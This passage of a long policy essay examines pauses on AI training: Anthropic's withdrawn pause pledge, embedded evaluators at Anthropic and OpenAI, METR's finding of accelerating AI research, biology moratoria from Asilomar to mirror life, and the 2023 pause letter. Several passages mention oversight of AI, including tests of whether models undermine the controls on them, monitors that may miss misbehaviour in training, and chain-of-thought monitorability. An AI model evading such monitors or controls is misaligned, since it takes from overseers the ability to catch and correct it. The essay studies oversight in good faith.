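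These accounts are compatible. The directors don't seem to have been trying to stop a particular model, but a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what executives tell it about safety reviews. The case is weak evidence about what would happen if a board halted a dangerous training run and explained why, because the directors in 2023 asked 770 people to accept a drastic decision without giving them anything they could check.

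### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also try to bind itself before it comes under competitive pressure. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If the models became more capable than the safeguards could handle, the company would pause training until the safeguards caught up. The aim was to decide when to pause while the harm a delay would do to the company was still remote, so that nobody would have to argue for a pause while the company was racing competitors.

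In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. It argued in the new policy, quoted by Axios, that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe. In that case $r$, the share of the risk that delay removes, would be negative. Anthropic would now consider delay mainly if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the pledge with a promise of regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work.

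Anthropic's reason is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company also had rivals. An advance commitment was meant to hold in this situation. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm.

Amodei still says, in an essay quoted by WSOC-TV, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong and then stop. Under the old pledge, outsiders could at least compare a test result with a threshold and accuse the company of breaking its word. That is much harder to do when the promise depends on what the chief executive believes.

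On the other hand, Anthropic postponed a pre-training run nine months after dropping the pledge, so it didn't need a binding rule to delay. But Anthropic itself chose how long to delay, which was at least six weeks. Under the original policy, the length would have depended on the state of the safeguards.

### Outsiders with a desk in the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also miss anything that depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses a model.

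On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman accepted the idea of employee-like access at OpenAI, according to Business Standard. The terms were harder to negotiate. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

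METR worked at Anthropic under three different sets of terms that autumn:

| METR's work | What it could see | What Anthropic could keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, published 20 October | The internal version of the report | Anything, or the whole review; it removed nothing |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, published 5 November | About 11 weeks of access to internal data, and about 15 staff interviews | Any non-public information; it removed most of the best evidence |
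| Embedded team of six, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Narrowly defined details, with no veto over findings |

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), describes itself as relatively lightweight. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled came from the second project, which McCandlish said had begun "well before" the September commitment and was separate from it. The estimate is therefore evidence of what outsiders can learn from generous access, but it doesn't show how well the embedded arrangement works.

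The embedded team has office space and company hardware, and can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. It can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Not seeing the architecture may matter for safety, because whether people can monitor a model's reasoning depends partly on whether its design makes it write the reasoning down. An evaluator who can't see the design might have to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

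Among Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where an evaluator needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also working with Anthropic, which pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should assess it. METR takes no payment for evaluations, though developers give it access to models and free use of them.

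OpenAI announced its arrangements with outside groups on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

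Critics said this wasn't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

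The approved-list rule is the most worrying of these limits because it prevents an employee with something awkward to report from speaking to Apollo in confidence, and many insiders already keep quiet for fear of retaliation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations credible partners and welcomes the work, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

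### What METR found at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the cause. Its main measure was an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmark scores, including those of models it hadn't released. METR compared the growth of the index since October 2025 with its earlier growth:

$$\frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}} \approx 1.9.$$

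The estimated rate of progress is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all its evidence, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's rough estimate at 80%. That explanation is less certain than the acceleration itself, because METR inferred it partly from interviews and surveys. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them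 with little thought and individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The doubling may not apply to all research. Progress may have been slower on vaguer work than on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade automatically. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. McCandlish accepted the point but argued, in the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),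 that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster and so worsen the risks that worried METR.

McCandlish's argument is plausible, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could say the same. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's researchers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to trust their conclusion anyway. Anthropic also let the conclusion through, but this is weaker reassurance because the company was two weeks from selling shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast.

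### Whether access changes decisions

An evaluator can change a developer's mind about the probability of serious harm only by finding something the developer doesn't know. Anthropic's leaders probably learned very little from METR's assessment of the company. McCandlish said many of its conclusions matched his own. On 12 September, when the assessment was less than half finished, Amodei had already written that progress had been much faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors.

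METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives outsiders an account besides the company's own, from a reviewer that had seen the private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and said the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

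The reviews also arrived late. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe. By then the model had been on sale for three months. METR published its opinion of the July models in November. A review on this schedule can influence the next model, but to affect the current one, an evaluator has to raise problems privately during training.

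Weeks after METR's report on acceleration, Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next pre-training run. This is weak evidence of METR's influence by the four tests. The timing fits and the delay was costly, but several other causes could also explain it, including the summer's break-ins. Amodei didn't attribute the decision to METR. He said that no specific incident or concern prompted it and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. OpenAI had paused some of its training in the summer without a comparable review.

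OpenAI's pilots have a better chance of changing a run directly, because they are meant to find failures the company has missed. If METR finds that OpenAI's monitors overlook a kind of misbehaviour in its largest RL run, the engineers can easily fix the monitors or remove a faulty environment. Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI's own researchers, who could use them most quickly. Of the four, Goodfire is also the least like an independent inspector, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

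A company could still reject an evaluator's finding that it should abandon a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. If the company rejected the finding, the evaluator could publish it, within the limits it had agreed to, and leave it to someone with more power to act. Mowshowitz wants Congress to act on METR's work by subpoenaing the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows.

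## Researchers who agree to stop their own work

The people who run an experiment can usually stop it without asking anyone. If they also think it is dangerous, their warning avoids most of the places where warnings get lost. But a laboratory that stops alone loses time and credit to its competitors, and if one of them does the same experiment, nobody is any safer. In the inequality for delay, $C$ is then high and $r$ is close to zero. A voluntary moratorium is meant to lower $C$ and raise $r$ by getting every group that could do the work to stop together.

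Biologists have tried this with recombinant DNA, bird flu, heritable gene editing and mirror life.

### The experiment Paul Berg gave up

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy them. She described the plan that June in a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes might spread among people and telephoned Berg to object.

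*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger. But he consulted other scientists, and that winter he shelved the experiment. Mertz gave it up too. In 1972 she helped to discover a much easier way of joining DNA, which might have made her the first person to clone a gene. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put her new molecules into bacteria, she said she had sterilised them instead. Berg later had his staff's blood tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had clearly been getting out of the test tubes, though none of the staff was reported ill.

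Their restraint left the field open to others. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other, instead of a tumour virus. By October 1973 they and another of Berg's students had copied frog DNA in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of gene cloning. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of the scientists who requested plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His laboratory had lost a major discovery by stopping alone, and others still planned the experiment.

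### What the 1974 letter asked for

In June 1973, after Boyer described the new method at a conference, the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he gathered a small group at MIT the following April. Berg recalled that the biologist Norton Zinder told the group that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991).

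The letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July. Its 11 signers, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they didn't already have, or new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics
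- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

Scientists could still join other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, though the signers wanted them to weigh such plans carefully. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee on the hazards, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signers admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

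A biologist could tell within minutes of reading this letter whether it covered a planned experiment and roughly when the question would come up again. Roy Curtiss, of the University of Alabama, pledged in a 16-page reply to stop his ongoing experiments of the first type. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, was furious, partly because *Nature* had dropped a word when it reprinted the letter, which made it seem to ban his long-standing research.

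Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that everyone observed the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light. But the claim is fairly believable, because biologists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation.

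Some scientists could impose conditions on others directly. In 1971 Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor, demanded samples of an unusual hybrid virus from Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH. Lewis was reluctant to share unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. He sent the samples the next month, but NIH eventually adopted such precautions for sharing the virus.

### How Asilomar ended the pause

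About 150 scientists, including some 60 from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed loudly. Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and the biologist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening a law professor described how scientists might be sued if someone got hurt. According to Fredrickson, this made the participants more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

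*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles that the conference adopted as its solution: containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design, and it should be as strong as the estimated risk required. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. *Trust in Science* discusses a related logical problem, that nobody could learn how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. Containment solved this by letting researchers do them at lower risk.

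On the last morning, the participants approved the organisers' statement, with only four or five voting against it. Watson and Cohen, two of the letter's 11 signers, were among the opponents. NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

Full guidelines followed in July 1976. They gave each kind of experiment two ratings:

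| Type of containment | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Physical (P1 to P4) | Standard laboratory practice | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving |
| Biological (EK1 to EK3) | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* | A weakened strain whose safety tests on animals had confirmed |

At EK2, the middle level of biological containment, about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria, so spilling that much might still leave ten survivors. The guidelines therefore combined biological and physical containment.

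A laboratory that ignored the rules could lose its NIH grants, which paid for the vast majority of this research. NIH began relaxing the rules in late 1978 as evidence grew that the research was safe. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on what people could have known in 1974. Francis Black of Yale had argued at an earlier meeting that safety measures would slow cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives the research would save. In hindsight the danger was slight, which supports Black's view. But the signers didn't have that evidence yet, and they stopped only some of the work for about seven months. The case shows that scientists can stop together when they give up little by doing so. It doesn't show whether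 they would have kept to a long moratorium on something truly dangerous, because NIH relaxed the rules as the fears faded.

### What the scientists kept off the agenda

The conference was so productive partly because its organisers had limited its scope. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers considered inviting the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but didn't. An open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, insisted that the public take part in the decision. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

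Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues more broadly that scientists reduced the issue to laboratory accidents, the risk they knew best, and then expected everyone else to defer to them. The scientists at the conference didn't consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, for example, and genetically modified crops later led to boycotts, lawsuits and a trade dispute.

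Berg replied that those possibilities were still far off and that scientists had to decide about experiments people were then planning. He also thought the conference had won public trust because more than a tenth of the attendees were journalists. His reply defends the agenda well but not the guest list, since a few outsiders could also have discussed laboratory accidents, in which lab workers and neighbours had an obvious interest.

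Money was another omission. In November 1974, four months after the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Berg was horrified when he found out. Cobb thinks that if the application had become widely known before or during the conference, people would have seen the scientists' self-regulation as a way of getting rich.

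The rules soon came under commercial pressure. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH hadn't yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach in February but kept working with the results before eventually destroying them. An observer who studied Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Boyer's company, Genentech, legally avoided the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines on natural DNA didn't cover. Yi quotes one of the chemists involved as saying that the controversy had influenced the change of plan. That outcome was arguably a success, because an artificial gene couldn't carry an unknown virus.

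### Sixty days without bird flu experiments

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out details of the teams' methods.

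On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that for 60 days they would not make new H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, or experiment with the ones they already had. The pause ended up lasting just over a year.

The changes in that time were mostly to the rules. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both studies in full, and the American board then reversed its advice. The US government introduced a policy for reviewing research that could be misused, and several countries considered what containment to require. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over, but only where governments had settled the conditions for the work. Scientists with American funding had to wait for further criteria, published that February.

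The H5N1 researchers stopped under more pressure than Berg had faced. In their letter, they defended the research as important and safe, and described the pause as time to explain the benefits of the work. They had already done the experiments that caused the alarm. Their pause is therefore good evidence that a small group of specialists can stop work for well beyond the period they promised, but weak evidence that a warning changed their minds. The dispute later resumed, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for some of the same work.

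### The scientists who knew about the gene-edited babies

By 2015, a tool called CRISPR had made it easy to alter DNA at a chosen point. A change to an embryo would pass to that person's descendants. In March 2015 a group that included Baltimore and Berg called on scientists not to try this in patients for the time being. At the end of that year, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

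These conditions were sensible, but nobody was responsible for deciding when they were met. In 2017 a report by the US National Academies added to the ambiguity by concluding that clinical trials might be acceptable in future under strict conditions.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead and edited human embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from those embryos, and a third child was born in 2019. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

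Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans. Matthew Porteus of Stanford and Mark DeWitt of Berkeley told him not to do it. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, urged him to get ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected by email but stayed on as an adviser until the news broke. None of them made the plan public. Stanford later investigated its staff and found no misconduct.

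Speaking out would have been harder for them than it looks now. They had heard about the plan in confidence, may have expected He to listen, and had no obvious place to report him. But the calls for restraint depended entirely on peer pressure, and the peers who knew the most applied it only in private. They recognized the risk and warned He about it, but he had already made up his mind.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, published a more specific request in *Nature*. They asked governments to ban clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could allow particular uses if it first gave public notice, assessed the case openly and found broad support at home. Research could continue on embryos that would not be implanted. No worldwide agreement followed, although the practice is illegal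 in most countries. Scientific academies set up an international commission instead. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha objected in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019) that one commission shouldn't set the agenda for the whole world.

In 2025 several gene-therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium. The same year an American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

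### Stopping before anyone can begin

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins from only one form and their DNA from only one. Chemists can make some of the mirror versions, which are useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium, with all its molecules reversed, would be much more dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

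In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away. They asked researchers not to try to make one, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. They didn't want to stop work on mirror molecules. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who co-wrote the paper, had been working towards a mirror cell and had given it up.

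In February 2025, 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. They couldn't agree on a single position for each subject, so the organisers published 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of attendees. Supporters of one entreaty rejected the idea that mirror life was inevitable. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester that year, and a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, carried on the discussion. UNESCO's bioethics committee, which can only advise governments, recommended a precautionary moratorium.

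The hardest question has been where to stop. A mirror ribosome (ribosomes build proteins) would be useful for making mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Banning only the finished bacterium might come too late, once every part was available, but banning the ribosome would forbid something harmless in itself and hinder drug researchers much more.

Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because once large financial interests are involved it is too late to restrict much. Mirror life fits this advice better than the other cases. It has not tested restraint much so far, because the scientists gave up something that none of them could yet make.

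### When voluntary moratoria hold

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Heritable editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do it | A growing number, mostly known to each other | Few specialist laboratories | Many | None yet |
| Materials and money | Shared samples, mostly NIH grants | Restricted viruses, mostly public grants | Cheap tools, some private money | Difficult chemistry, mostly research grants |
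| Commercial stakes | Small at first, then large | Small | Growing | Small for cells, larger for molecules |
| Precision of request | High | High | Low in 2015, higher in 2019 | High for the bacterium, disputed for the steps before it |
| End date | A conference early in 1975 | 60 days | None in 2015, perhaps five years in 2019 | None; depends on evidence of safety |
| Outcome | No known breach; rules followed | Lasted about a year; rules followed | Broken by 2018 | No mirror cell known |

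Four cases can't separate these conditions from each other, but the number of groups has a simple effect. If $n$ groups could do the work, and each breaks the agreement with probability $b$ independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is

$$(1-b)^n.$$

With $b$ at 2%, the chance that every group complies is about 90% for five groups but only 13% for a hundred. The numbers are invented, and groups aren't independent, since one breach encourages others. But they show why the agreement not to do heritable editing was so vulnerable to a single breach. The vast majority of scientists able to edit an embryo never used one to start a pregnancy, but one man did, and that was enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.

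An end date probably helps too, since researchers give up less by stopping. But both successful pauses ended with rules that funders could enforce, and without those rules everyone would have started again on the end date.

### Whether AI training meets these conditions

Only a handful of companies can afford a frontier training run, so few developers would have to agree to a pause. But a company under competitive pressure is more likely to break an agreement than a university biologist is. If six developers each had an independent 20% chance of breaking it, all six would comply only 26% of the time. A long pause would also give more companies time to catch up.

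The comparison with Berg's moratorium is much weaker on control. Berg could shelve an experiment because he ran the laboratory. AI researchers don't own the chips, and if they stop work, their employer can give the job to someone else. Only the chief executives could join a moratorium in Berg's sense, and they have to answer to investors. Most of the people who signed the 2023 open letter requesting a six-month pause on training weren't in a position to carry it out.

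Of the conditions that affect whether researchers can agree to stop their own work, commercial stakes are the least favorable in AI. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work for disputes full of economic self-interest, and Cobb said it was already too late for AI. Cobb went too far, given that OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026. But each company decided on its own and set its own terms, so those pauses aren't evidence that rivals can stop together.

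A joint agreement is harder to trust when members can break it in secret. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have gained little without publishing, but an AI developer could train a forbidden model and privately use it to improve the next one. So although the biologists managed without monitoring, an AI moratorium would need some way to check on its members, such as embedded evaluators or records of how companies use their chips.

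How precise a moratorium can be depends on what it covers. A pause on "dangerous" models would repeat the mistake of 2015, because developers would disagree about which models were dangerous and often couldn't tell until training was under way. A limit on computing power would be clearer, but better methods let developers train more capable models on the same chips. AI also has no equivalent of the P1 to P4 containment levels that laboratories everywhere recognise, so it would be hard to agree in advance on the safeguards needed to resume training.

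Narrower requests have a better chance of success than a call for a general halt. Developers could agree not to train on a model's chain of thought, or not to give models open access to the internet during reinforcement learning. Either limit would be much closer to the Berg letter's, which covered two types of experiment, and most work could continue. The researchers who warned about the chain of thought included staff of several competing developers, so the people who would have to stop already know each other, as Berg's colleagues did. But the researchers who gave that warning asked companies to weigh the risk, and didn't pledge to stop.

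## Open letters to AI companies from outside

People outside the AI companies can publicly ask them to give up their training runs. The organisers of an open letter address it to a developer or a whole industry, but they also want journalists, voters and governments to read it. If it works, readers learn about a danger they hadn't heard of and see that many experts agree about it. The developer then has to reply, because reporters and legislators keep asking and people start to take its silence as a sign that it has no answer.

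In the inequality for delay, a letter probably affects $s$, the share of the loss that the developer counts as its own, more than $p$, the developer's estimate of the danger. A letter can also embolden other experts. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark said that many people had been anxious about AI but feared being called "Luddite scaremongers". His main goal with the best-known letter, published in March 2023, was to make them feel safe talking about it.

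### The request for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark leads, dated its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days later. The signers asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly, the signers said, governments should impose a moratorium.

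The signers wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm. They didn't ask for a pause on AI research in general.

OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of their computing power. The letter quoted this and added, "We agree. That point is now." Given its earlier statement, OpenAI could not easily argue that such limits were unreasonable in principle, though it could still argue that it was too early for them.

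The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts including the leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Other signers first saw it when the institute asked for their names. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at the launch, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the smaller AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also mentions DeepMind engineers among the signers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign.

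The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people added false names, some of them maliciously. This allowed critics to question the list of signatories instead of the letter's argument.

### How the companies replied

At an MIT event in April, Sam Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He added that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the company wasn't and "won't for some time". But he agreed with "parts of the thrust", Business Insider reports, and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release.

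*Senate Hearing 118-037* records Altman's more precise answer to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 16 May, when he testified that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. He rejected a "calendar-clock pause" and asked what the companies would do when the six months ended. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and need to pause, but said it had seen no such reason yet. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, doubted that a pause was practical. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said elsewhere that he didn't see how to arrange one without governments.

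Altman was right to ask what would happen after six months. The signers' answer was the shared safety rules, but the institute admitted in its FAQs that the wider work would take longer than that. By contrast, the biologists who paused in 1974 had a conference coming up and a funder that could enforce the conference's decisions.

### Whether any training run changed

Nobody has identified a training run that a company cancelled, shrank or started later because of the letter.

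By Altman's account, OpenAI didn't train a successor to GPT-4 during the six months, but he presented this as an existing plan and rejected the request. He also had other reasons to wait. He told the senators that OpenAI was so short of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, that it would be better off if people used its products less. In April he had said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

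If OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5, promising not to train it for six months should have changed little for the company. Altman may have refused because one promise would make the next request harder to turn down, or because the promise might have covered other work. In The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he says OpenAI was building things "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out". That spring the company was connecting ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, warned the senators about giving models internet access, but a limit on training larger models wouldn't have prevented that access.

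In May 2023, Google released its PaLM 2 model and said that the successor, Gemini, was still in training. When it announced Gemini in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. This is the clearest case of a developer training what the signers had asked it not to train, though Google hasn't said exactly when it trained the largest version. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 came out in July, but neither was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, so the request arguably didn't cover them. Also in July, Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, which released its first model in November.

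In *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), the institute's executive director concedes that the companies "have not paused" and, if anything, have sped up. The admission is credible because the institute would have liked to claim success.

The letter did get a developer to disclose its training plans. Altman gave his assurance about GPT-5 when a senator asked him about the letter. The public rarely learns what a company is going to train, and a chief executive who has told Congress his plans risks embarrassment if he quietly changes them.

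### Why experts signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signers for their reasons. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), which was not peer-reviewed, they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and none of those interviewed was strongly confident that one was realistic.

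Several signers didn't agree with the letter's text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read all of it. A large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter, and many cared more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. But they all thought AI development was moving too fast.

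The signers hoped to influence different people. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down, though he admitted this was impossible to know. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others mainly wanted the public to pay attention.

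These answers may not be fully reliable. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after Altman had rejected the request, and people who have just failed to get something may wrongly recall that they never expected it. The same may be true of Tegmark, who said in September that he had never expected an immediate pause. The sample is also small, and people with doubts about the letter may have been more eager to talk.

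If the answers are roughly right, though, they explain why the letter put so little pressure on the companies. Marcus told the senators that he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", and that he would rather focus a moratorium on releasing models than on training them. A chief executive who hears this from a signer has little reason to fear consequences for refusing the pause. The employees who petitioned for a slowdown in 2026 could at least put pressure on their companies by leaving.

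### One sentence about extinction

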